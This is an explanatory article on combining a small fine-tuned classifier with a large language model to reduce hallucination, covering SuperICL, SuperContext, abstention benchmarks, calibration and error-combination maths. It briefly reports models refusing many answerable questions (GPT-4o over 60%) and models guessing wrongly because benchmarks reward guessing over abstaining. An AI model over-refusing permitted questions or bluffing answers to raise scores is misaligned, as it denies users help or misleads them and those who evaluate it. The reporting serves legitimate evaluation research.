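# Combining a small task-specific classifier with a large language model to reduce hallucination

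## The two models and the errors they are meant to reduce

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false or that the text they are given does not support. One proposed remedy pairs the large model with a much smaller one trained on labelled examples of a single task, such as judging whether a review is favourable or whether a paragraph answers a question. The large model receives the small model's prediction, usually with a confidence score, and writes the final answer.

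A question about a paragraph on the US Endangered Species Act shows the kind of error at stake. The paragraph lists older conservation measures, including a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of two kinds of whale and a 1940 law called the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't give the name, and the right response is to point that out. The tempting wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a name that appears in the same sentence as the treaty. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) published this example with SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to an older set of answerable ones. Paid workers had to write unanswerable questions that were about the paragraph and for which it contained something of the right type to serve as a wrong answer. About half of all wrong answers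 to these questions, from both programs and people, exactly matched the intended one.

Language models also get such questions wrong. *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT at the time handled only about a third of the unanswerable questions correctly. Later models do better but are still unreliable. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer and introduced a defect, such as by removing the one fact the answer needed. The best of more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused correctly 73.0% of the time on single passages. That figure slightly understates how often it was right to refuse, because a refusal counted only if the model also named the right kind of defect.

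A small model can learn to spot such questions. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, trained RoBERTa-large only to judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question. It was right on 90.2% of SQuAD 2.0 cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model more than twenty times its size, reached 81.9% when prompted with the same yes-or-no question, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4o reached 95.5%. RoBERTa-large runs at a small fraction of their cost.

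*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, found a closer result. It measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On SQuAD 2.0, a trained DeBERTa-v3-large, another small model, scored 0.913, the same as GPT-5.4-mini with only a prompt. A third small model, ModernBERT-large, scored 0.50 after training, which is no better than guessing. Abbes and colleagues had got 86.4% accuracy from a smaller version of ModernBERT on the same dataset, so how these models are trained evidently matters a good deal.

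### What the two models are

Both models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts large language models at billions of parameters or more, and small ones at between a few million and a few hundred million. Here, a large language model is also a general text generator that receives its task through a prompt, the text a user or program sends it, without being retrained for that task. Often only the company that built it can fully retrain it, because the company keeps the weights private.

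Developers create the small model by fine-tuning. They take a network that has already learned general patterns of language and train it further on labelled examples of one task, which changes its weights. The resulting classifier picks a label from a fixed list or marks an answer in a text. Most classifiers in this work are encoders, networks that turn a whole passage into numbers and don't generate text. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, and ELECTRA-large, another common choice, has 334 million. To build their detector, Abbes and colleagues joined each passage to its question with a separator mark and trained the encoder to label each pair grounded or ungrounded. By their count, classifying one pair with RoBERTa-large takes about a fifteenth of the computation that Llama-3.1-8B needs.

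A classifier also gives a probability for its own prediction, called its confidence. *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from a test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing. In the first, one sentence reports that nobody knew whether a man would face charges, and the other that he had been unarmed. The classifier, RoBERTa-large, wrongly called them equivalent, with a confidence of 0.51. In the second, about counts of West Nile virus, it correctly answered "not equivalent", with a confidence of 0.98. A language model given these confidences has some reason to discount the first prediction and accept the second. The confidences are reliable only if they are well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten predictions made at 0.9 are correct.

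Large models can also use labelled examples, but in a more limited way. In-context learning means placing a few solved examples, or demonstrations, in the prompt before the new case, without changing the model's weights. According to Xu and colleagues, the usual number is 16 or 32 because GPT-3.5 could take only 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) at a time. A classifier can learn from all 130,319 examples in the SQuAD 2.0 training set. Prompt limits have grown a great deal since 2023, but few people would want to pay to include a hundred thousand examples with every question.

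The classifier's weakness is that it may learn patterns specific to one source. Out-of-distribution data are test cases from a different source or domain than its training data. Yang and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on sentences from film reviews and tested it on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. IMDB reviews are also about films, so they are closer to the training data than a complaint about a kettle would be.

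### Three errors under one name

Papers on this method use "hallucination" for errors that differ in kind, and a remedy for one of them need not touch the others.

Answering an unanswerable question is the clearest case, because the text does not support any answer. The model should abstain instead. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, define abstention as a response that "refrains from directly answering the question", for example by admitting ignorance or pointing out what is missing. Across 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, they found that larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse than their counterparts without it, by 24% on average. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) still describes confident answers without sufficient evidence as frequent,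 but it bases this on earlier benchmarks.

Counting only hallucinations can make a model that refuses too many questions look excellent, so a fair evaluation must also count unnecessary refusals. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on single passages, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

Another group of errors consists of output that the task did not allow or that the evidence does not support. A model asked to call a review "positive" or "negative" may write "mixed". This answer fails to follow instructions but is not obviously false, since the review may well be mixed. Xu and colleagues accept a label only if it matches the list exactly, so their scores count such answers as ordinary mistakes, and nobody can tell how many there were.

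Unsupported reasons are harder to catch, because they can accompany a correct label and accuracy scores measure only the labels. In one worked example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly rejects the classifier's label of "equivalent" for two sentences about the Washington sniper suspects, but wrongly explains that the sentences concern different people, John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo. Both sentences name both men; the difference is which one will testify at the other's hearing. Yang and colleagues also asked for reasons and warn that these may contain hallucinations.

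Another error is misclassification, where the model picks the wrong label from the right list, such as marking a hostile review as positive. Yang and colleagues also call this hallucination. A wrong label is a false output, so the definition can be stretched to cover it, but then every mistake on every test is a hallucination and the word means no more than "error". If a system sorts 1,000 film reviews and its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, it labels 50 more reviews correctly. This improvement in classification is not by itself evidence of less hallucination, because the system invented nothing before or after the change.

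A program can avoid hallucination entirely without being accurate or useful. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that a program that abstains on every question in the SQuAD 2.0 test set scores 48.9 out of 100, because nearly half the questions have no answer.

Some classification tasks are more closely related to hallucination than others. In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to judging whether a passage supports an answer. Parchiev and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's good result on answerability to its earlier training on inference. A better inference classifier could therefore reduce hallucination in a way that a better sentiment classifier could not, if a system used its output to decide whether to answer. Researchers would still have to count the unsupported answers before and after the change.

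### Where the classifier can act

The classifier can be used in three ways. The main approach puts its prediction for each case into the language model's prompt as a reference, which the language model may follow or override. Other systems use the classifier before the language model, to decide which inputs reach it, or after it, to check its output.

| Position of the classifier | What the classifier does | What is left to the language model | Example |
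|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the prompt | Supplies a reference prediction, usually with its confidence | The final answer, including the choice to override | SuperICL, SuperContext |
| Before the language model | Chooses which cases go through (routing, when it does so by confidence) or narrows the options | Only the cases or options that remain | Answerability filter of Abbes and colleagues |
| After the language model | Checks whether the text supports the answer | A retry or an abstention, if the check fails | MiniCheck, a fact checker |

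These positions give the small model very different amounts of control. A language model cannot invent an answer to a question it never receives, so a gate works even when the model does not follow warnings in its prompt. But if the gate wrongly blocks an answerable question, no later step can correct the mistake. Abbes and colleagues tested only the gate's verdicts and generated no answers behind it, so their 90.2% measures detection and does not show how many hallucinations the filter would prevent in use. A checker placed after the large model can use the answer as well as the passage and the question, but it runs only after the system has spent the computation needed to generate that answer.

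The method of putting the classifier's output in the prompt dates to May 2023, when Xu and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft introduced SuperICL (Super In-Context Learning). They paired GPT-3.5 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and gave the language model the classifier's prediction and confidence for each demonstration and for the new case. They wanted to make results more accurate and more stable, because in-context learning can be sensitive to the choice and even the order of the demonstrations. Their abstract does not mention hallucination.

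Yang and colleagues introduced that claim in December 2023 with SuperContext, a method that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Their abstract lists minimising hallucinations among its benefits. They kept the basic idea, moved the tests to out-of-distribution data, and added reading questions from SQuAD 2.0. Eight of their nine tasks cover language understanding, such as sentiment, inference and grammar, and are scored by how well the output matches the correct label or rating. Only SQuAD 2.0 tests whether the system declines to answer questions that have no answer, and its test questions came from the same dataset as the training examples. The evidence on unfamiliar data and the evidence on hallucination therefore come from separate experiments.

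In *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) group methods by whether they target performance, cost, privacy or trustworthiness. They place SuperICL under performance, as a small model guiding a large one, alongside a variant that supplies predictions from several classifiers. SuperContext is absent from their main table. Routing comes under cost. They discuss hallucination under trustworthiness, where they place MiniCheck and other small models that check a large model's output. These placements are editorial judgements, not findings, but placing SuperICL under performance matches what its experiments measured.

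## Why a classifier might reduce hallucination, and for which tasks

A classifier's prediction might help a language model for four reasons. The classifier has learned the task from thousands of labelled examples, its confidence provides a measure of uncertainty from outside the language model, judging an answer may be easier than producing one, and the two models may make different mistakes. These reasons lead to different predictions, and some have more to do with accuracy than with hallucination.

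### Learning the task from thousands of labels

Yang and colleagues distinguish task knowledge from domain knowledge. Task knowledge is knowing how to apply a particular set of labels, such as how strict to be when deciding that one sentence follows from another. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject matter, much of which language models learn from their training text. SuperContext is based on the assumption that classifiers are strong on the task and language models on the domain. The language model uses the classifier's output much as it might use search results, but for help with the task rather than for facts.

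If this is right, the classifier should help most where a prompt conveys the labelling conventions badly, and hardly at all where they are obvious. The models' separate scores on unfamiliar data fit this fairly well. For sentiment, ChatGPT without demonstrations scored 94.83 and the classifier, ELECTRA-large, scored 94.84, so there was nothing to gain from adding the classifier. For MNLI, an inference task with three possible labels, ChatGPT without demonstrations scored 41.54, not far above guessing, while ELECTRA-large scored 87.30. Sixteen demonstrations raised ChatGPT's score to 64.24, and choosing the 16 most similar to each test case did no better (64.19).

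The explanation fails where the classifier's training doesn't carry over to new text. When tested on grammar with sentences from a textbook, ELECTRA-large scored 40.29 and ChatGPT with 16 demonstrations scored 47.15.

The number of labelled examples a classifier needs also varies a lot. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, fine-tuned two small encoders on increasing numbers of examples and recorded when the better one overtook the best large model. The large models included GPT-4o mini and open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, some of which they also fine-tuned on the same examples.

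| Task | Labels needed to match a prompt without demonstrations | Labels needed to match in-context learning | Labels needed to match a fine-tuned larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a request (SNIPS) | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| News topic (AG News) | 40 | 300 | 2,500 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 350 | 375 | 750 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 350 | 500 | 1,800 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 4,250 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
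| Sentiment (SST-2) | 350 | 9,000 | 20,000 |

Pecher and colleagues report that about 100 labels were enough on average, but BoolQ, the task closest to checking an answer against a passage, needed thousands. When they allowed for variation between training runs, no number of labels was enough to beat in-context learning reliably on BoolQ. Today's language models are stronger than the ones they tested, so more labels are probably needed now. The last column also suggests that anyone who can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model may do better to use the labels for that than to train an encoder and pass its predictions to another model.

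A classifier that distinguishes the labels better should reduce the number of wrong labels. This should reduce hallucination only when the labels themselves indicate whether an answer is supported, as "answerable" and "unanswerable" do.

### Doubt from outside the language model

Language models are poor at abstaining when they are unsure. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In runs where the prompt offered 75% or 90% of full credit for abstaining, all four models still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by never answering.

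A classifier's confidence scores could make the language model more cautious. If they do, removing them from the prompt should make the results worse. Xu and colleagues found this on MRPC, where accuracy was 86.03% with confidence scores and 83.09% without them, exactly what the classifier scored by itself. Yang and colleagues found that without confidence scores, ChatGPT's results matched ELECTRA-large's to two decimal places on seven of eight tasks, apparently because it was copying the classifier's labels. On the eighth, MNLI, it scored about ten points below the classifier.

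Yang and colleagues also found that the combined system was right more often when the classifier was more confident. This is weaker evidence, because a system that copied every label from a reasonably calibrated classifier would show the same pattern. Most of their cases had a confidence above 0.9, so the score could prompt a second look in only a few.

A classifier's confidence would be a weaker reason to add one if the language model could measure its own doubt equally well. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple self-check in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers conflicted. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. The self-check needs no labelled data, but it misses errors that the model makes both times, and a separate classifier might help catch those. A fair test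 of a classifier's confidence would compare it with this kind of self-check on the same questions.

### Judging an answer and producing one

Recognising a good answer seems easier than coming up with one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea for models that have just finished pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

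They start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They assume that the training data contain only valid texts. They then turn the language model into a judge: it accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Half of the judge's test consists of texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. Let err be the probability that the language model produces an error, and err_iiv the judge's error rate on this "is it valid" test. Then:

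err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts it accepts and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. When the model responds to prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones.

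Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It gets the valid half of the test wrong and the other half right, for an error rate of 0.5. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, and δ is zero because the judge accepts nothing. The bound is therefore 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

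The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each wrongly accepted error makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice its share of the test. Each wrongly rejected valid text counts in the test at half its training probability. A calibrated model must produce texts from the rejected group about as often as they occur in the training data. Valid texts in that group account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest of the group's output must be errors.

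None of this proves that an added classifier helps. The judge in the bound is the language model itself with a cut-off, so adding a better outside judge changes neither side of the inequality. The bound implies that a calibrated model that judges badly must produce errors, but one that judges well may produce them too. Later training can worsen the model's calibration, which makes δ large and the bound uninformative. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The judge is also tested on randomly chosen errors, which should be easier to spot than a tempting one like "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

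For some questions, a small classifier would be no better informed than the language model. Kalai and colleagues show that when facts follow no pattern, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A classifier trained on other people's birthdays can't predict the ones the model gets wrong.

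The advantage of judging also disappears when there are only two possible answers. For multiple-choice questions with C options, one of them correct, the bound becomes:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest judging error that any model of the same type can reach. With two options the multiplier is 1. This makes sense, since deciding whether "positive" is the right label for a review is the same job as choosing between "positive" and "negative". The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a benefit in sentiment classification.

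A classifier is more promising for questions about a supplied passage. It only has to decide whether the passage contains an answer, a yes-or-no judgement with patterns it can learn, whereas producing the answer means finding the right words among many. A classifier that is good at this judgement should therefore reduce invented answers. This prediction would be wrong if the language model still answered questions that the classifier had correctly marked as unanswerable.

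That could well happen. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' own tests encourage guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the factual questions mentioned above, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because GPT-5-mini often abstained, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong.

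"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing how tests are scored rather than adding another model. A test could announce that a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is three points, and an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average. Training on SQuAD 2.0 already rewards a classifier for abstaining, since "no answer" is the correct label for many of the training examples. But if the language model writes the final answer, it may still guess.

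### Combining two opinions

If two models make different mistakes, their agreement is stronger evidence than either prediction alone. If each model's confidence is also well calibrated and their errors are independent given the right answer, the odds that their shared answer is correct are the product of the two models' individual odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability each model assigns to that answer.

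Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. One model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80, which is odds of 4, and the other gives it 0.70, which is odds of 2.33. The product is 9.33, or a probability of 0.90. If the second model instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, its odds are 0.43, the product is 1.71, and the probability of "yes" drops to 0.63. (If the two answers are not equally likely beforehand, both models' odds already include that fact, so the product has to be divided once by the prior odds.)

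The answer was still "yes" after the second model disagreed. A second model improves accuracy only when its prediction is strong enough to change some answers, and that depends on confidence varying from case to case. If the first model had given "yes" a probability of 0.60, the same disagreement would have lowered it to 0.39 and changed the answer to "no".

These figures don't hold if the two models err on the same questions more often than chance would predict. The table below uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, of which one model gets 800 right and the other 700. In the middle column, their errors are independent. In the last column, they share more errors, perhaps because the same misleading word leads both to the wrong answer.

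| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 650 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 150 |
| Only the better model right | 240 | 150 |
| Only the weaker model right | 140 | 50 |
| Share right when they agree | 90% | 81% |
| Better model's share right when they disagree | 63% | 75% |

When the two models tend to make the same errors, their agreement is barely more reliable than the better model alone, so the odds rule's 0.90 is too high. Its 0.63 is too low, because when the models disagree, the weaker one is now usually wrong.

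*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much this matters in practice. In the study, 145 people and five neural networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The estimated correlation between judgements was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Pairs of one person and one network often did best, but only if the two were about equally accurate. On the most distorted images, these mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the combination used both members' confidence and 67.4% when it used neither's.

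An encoder and a language model are both neural networks trained on large amounts of similar text, so together they may resemble the pairs of networks more than the mixed pairs. It is better to measure the correlation between them than to assume they are independent. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses a rule that learns this correlation from data for a person and a language model.

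A more basic problem is that nobody has shown that a prompted language model combines opinions in this way. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told each model the answer and accuracy of another model, which was fictional, so they could vary both freely. They compared the resulting change in confidence with the change probability theory prescribes.

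Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, reacted too strongly to disagreement. When it couldn't see its own earlier answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice only 1.1 times as far. When told that an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, it usually switched answers unless its initial confidence was above about 0.96. Under the odds rule, it should have kept any answer with an initial confidence above 0.70, including the one in the example above that ends at 0.63. It often switched even when the adviser was no better than chance. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight.

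Gemma switched its answer in 85.0% of cases with opposing advice when it wasn't shown its earlier answer, and in 39.2% when it was. SuperICL and SuperContext supply the classifier's prediction before the language model has answered, which is closer to the first condition, where Gemma switched too readily. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer can apply the odds rule in ordinary code. The developer then needs a probability that the language model produced before it was given the classifier's prediction, and some providers don't make these probabilities available.

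### When the method is worth trying

The method needs enough labelled data to make the classifier competitive. That may mean a few hundred examples for sorting news by topic and several thousand for answering questions about a passage. The examples should also resemble the cases the system will handle.

The task should have a fixed set of outputs or contain a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a passage answers a question, even if the answer itself can be anything. Asking when a person was born, without providing a supporting text, meets neither condition.

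The two models should make different errors, which a developer can check by running both on a few hundred labelled cases. If the models are right 80% and 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 6% of cases. If both are wrong much more often than that, combining them helps little. Their accuracy should also be reasonably close. In tests by Xu and colleagues on inference in 15 languages, GPT-3.5 and a small multilingual model scored 76.79% and 77.07% in Spanish, and 81.38% together. In Urdu they scored 51.18% and 63.57%, and the combination scored 57.90%, worse than the small model by itself. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain. In French the two models were only about two points apart, but combining them added less than half a point.

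Finally, each model should have some information that the other lacks. A language model can improve just by copying a more accurate classifier, and ChatGPT overrode ELECTRA-large in only 3.02% of cases. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly notes that if people do best by always following a more accurate AI's advice, it is unclear why they are involved. Sometimes only one side helps the other, as in a study of credit decisions. If the language model has nothing to add to the classifier's label, the classifier can answer alone at a fraction of the cost.

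## Training the classifier and calibrating its confidence

A useful classifier needs good predictions and confidence scores that match how often it is right. The steps, in order, are to fix the labels, split the data, choose a small model, train it, calibrate it, and test it on data from another source. The published algorithms for SuperICL and SuperContext go straight from training to prediction, so the confidences in their prompts are apparently uncalibrated.

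### From labelled data to a trained model

Training starts with choosing the labels, because the classifier can only predict labels that appear in its training data. For questions about a passage, the labels have to include "unanswerable" for the classifier to be able to recommend abstention. Each example should also have one clear label. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) sorted social-media posts into joy, sadness, anger and fear, and removed 5,237 texts that carried more than one of these labels.

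The developer then splits the data into three parts. The training part sets the classifier's weights, the calibration part adjusts its confidence, and the test part stays unused until the end. With 5,000 examples, a split of 3,500, 500 and 1,000 would be reasonable. Copies of a text should all go into the same part, or the classifier will be tested on texts it was trained on. When splitting their data, Piccolo and colleagues counted two posts as copies if they differed only in capitals, digits, punctuation, symbols or emoji.

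The choice of small model can affect accuracy more than adding the language model does. When Xu and colleagues replaced RoBERTa-large with DeBERTa-v3-large, the classifier's own accuracy on MRPC rose from 83.09% to 90.44%. Adding GPT-3.5 to RoBERTa-large raised accuracy only to 86.03%, and adding it to DeBERTa-v3-large gained half a point.

To train the model, the developer adds a small output layer with one score per label and makes repeated passes through the examples, adjusting the weights to make the correct labels more probable. With too many passes, the model starts to memorise the examples. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) trained three encoders for up to four passes and usually got the best results within the first. The results were measured by F1 on a validation set, another portion of the data kept out of training. F1 combines the share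 of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the model finds. Valdes Gonzalez also proposes choosing which version to keep by taking its validation F1 and subtracting the gap between training and validation F1. A version with 99 in training and 94 in validation would get 89, while one with 95 and 93.5 would get 92 and be kept instead.

Developers often give extra weight to examples of a rare label, as Piccolo and colleagues did. The classifier then learns as if the label were more common than it is, which distorts its probabilities. Piccolo and colleagues removed this distortion in a supplementary calibration analysis. Training results also vary by chance. Across three runs that differed only in their random seed, the best and worst F1 scores were typically about two points apart, so a single run is a poor basis for choosing between similar models.

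### How encoders compare with prompted language models

A classifier is worth training only if it adds something to a current language model. Recent comparisons are mixed. Valdes Gonzalez trained encoders on between 25,000 and 560,000 examples and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On news topics, the best encoder reached an F1 of 94.6 and the best language model 91.4. On SST-2, a set of short pieces of film reviews, both scored 94.4. On full IMDB reviews, Claude scored 96.5 and the best encoder 94.8. The encoders cost between $5 and $33 per million texts and the language models between $192 and $2,702, but a system that sends every case to both models still pays the full cost of the language model.

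Studies of smaller languages show a similar division. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a BERT-type encoder on sentiment, but most did worse than one on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) reports that GPT-5 beat the strongest Latvian encoder on sentiment (71.5 to 69.3) but lost to it on grammar, name recognition and a question-answering task. These results fit the idea that a classifier mostly contributes knowledge of how to apply the labels.

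Encoders do worse than language models when the task depends on knowledge of the world. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*. On Chinese hate speech disguised with similar-sounding words, the best encoder was right 84.5% of the time and an open language model 68.6%. On true and false factual statements, the language model did better, at 85.7% to the best encoder's 75.7%. A small classifier is therefore probably unreliable for checking facts when it has no passage to compare them with.

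Piccolo and colleagues' results challenge SuperContext the most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with no training on the task, averaged an F1 of 0.706 across ten emotion datasets in five languages. An encoder trained separately on each dataset averaged 0.717, but the gap varied widely between datasets. The encoder led by 21 points on GoEmotions, which had 24,802 training examples, and trailed by 14 on a German dataset with 1,388. When Piccolo and colleagues tested each encoder on datasets it wasn't trained on, the average F1 fell to 0.553, about 15 points below GPT-6 Luna.

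SuperContext is meant for this situation. In 2023 the classifier averaged 79.86 on unfamiliar data and ChatGPT averaged 66.67, so the language model could improve a lot by copying the classifier's predictions. With a newer language model, the classifier's prediction may be less accurate than the model's own. Annotators probably disagree more about emotions than about inference, so an inference classifier may transfer better, but a developer should check this.

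### Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

A trained classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for label i, and T is a number called the temperature, which is 1 during training. The confidence is the largest probability. Training pushes the correct label's probability towards 1, even on examples the model already gets right, and raw confidences often end up too high.

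The usual measure of the problem is expected calibration error. The developer sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / n) × |acc_k − conf_k|

where n_k is the number of predictions in bin k and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions. It states 800 of them at 0.95, and 82% of these are right. It states the other 200 at 0.70, and 66% of these are right. The error is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.112, or 11.2 percentage points.

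Temperature scaling corrects this by changing T after training. With two labels, a confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 4.36 to 1, or a probability of about 0.81, close to the observed 82%. The same temperature turns 0.70 into 0.60, a little too low for predictions that are right 66% of the time. Overall, the error falls to 1.6 points. The predicted labels stay the same because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

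In practice, the developer chooses T for the whole calibration set rather than for one bin. A short search finds the value that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, did this for RoBERTa on three tasks. On data from the same source as the training set, RoBERTa's calibration error was already low, at 1.8 to 2.3 points, and scaling lowered it to 0.8 to 0.9.

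Other encoders start out with much worse calibration. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, warn of severe miscalibration even on data similar to the training set. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models with six or more layers had calibration errors of about 3 points, while a four-layer model had an error of 16.5 points.

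More training data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a calibration error of 9.6 points when a small encoder was trained on a tenth of the data, and 4.1 points with a fifth. But with all the data, the encoder's average confidence was still 6.6 points above its accuracy. The smallest run left only 14 examples for fitting the temperatures. If a classifier's true accuracy is 82%, an estimate of that accuracy from 14 examples has a standard error of about ten points, compared with less than two from 500.

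A low calibration error can also be misleading. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.9, predictions of "unanswerable" are right 99% of the time and predictions of "answerable" 81% of the time. If there are equal numbers of each, average accuracy in that bin is 90% and its calibration error is zero, yet the classifier is overconfident by nine points when it predicts "answerable". For this method, calibration is worth measuring separately for each label.

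### Demonstrations need predictions on unseen examples

SuperICL's demonstrations show the classifier's prediction and confidence next to the correct label. The language model can use these examples to learn how much to rely on the classifier, provided the examples resemble the cases it handles later.

The algorithm Xu and colleagues describe fine-tunes the classifier on a training set and then draws the demonstrations at random from the same set. The classifier has already seen the correct answers to these examples, so its accuracy and confidence on them will usually be higher than on new ones. Suppose it is right on 99% of its training examples and 83% of new cases. A set of 32 demonstrations would then have only about a 28% chance of containing any mistake, whereas 32 new cases would contain five or six on average, so the language model would have little chance to learn when to override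 the classifier.

The effect may have been modest in their experiments. One of the demonstrations was a pair of news sentences that their classifier got wrong with a confidence of 0.51, so it had not memorised all its training data. Demonstrations also raised accuracy on MRPC from 83.59% to 86.03%. We don't know whether better-calibrated confidences would have raised it further, because their ablations don't include that comparison.

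The standard remedy is out-of-fold prediction. The developer divides the training data into, say, five parts and trains five classifiers, each on a different four. Each classifier then predicts labels for the remaining part, so every example gets a prediction from a model that never trained on it. A final classifier, trained on all five parts, handles new cases. Its confidences won't perfectly match those of the five temporary classifiers, because each of those trained on a fifth less data.

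Some models, such as random forests, can make held-out predictions without extra training. A random forest trains each decision tree on a random sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. An out-of-bag prediction for an example uses only the trees that didn't train on it.

Five extra training runs may be excessive for an encoder when the prompt holds only 16 or 32 demonstrations. The developer could instead set aside a few dozen labelled examples before training and use those as demonstrations. The developer should use the same temperature to calibrate the classifier's confidence on the demonstrations and the new case, so that 0.8 means the same thing throughout the prompt.

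The same precaution applies to calibrating a language model's own probabilities. In *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026) put some of the available demonstrations in the prompt and test the model on the rest, then repeat this with different subsets, so the model is never tested on an example that is in its prompt.

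### A rising curve does not show calibration

Yang and colleagues found that the combined system does better when the classifier is more confident, a pattern they call "calibration laws". Their charts group cases by ELECTRA-large's confidence, from 0.4 to 1.0. The trend appears for ChatGPT, for Llama 2 and for ELECTRA-large by itself.

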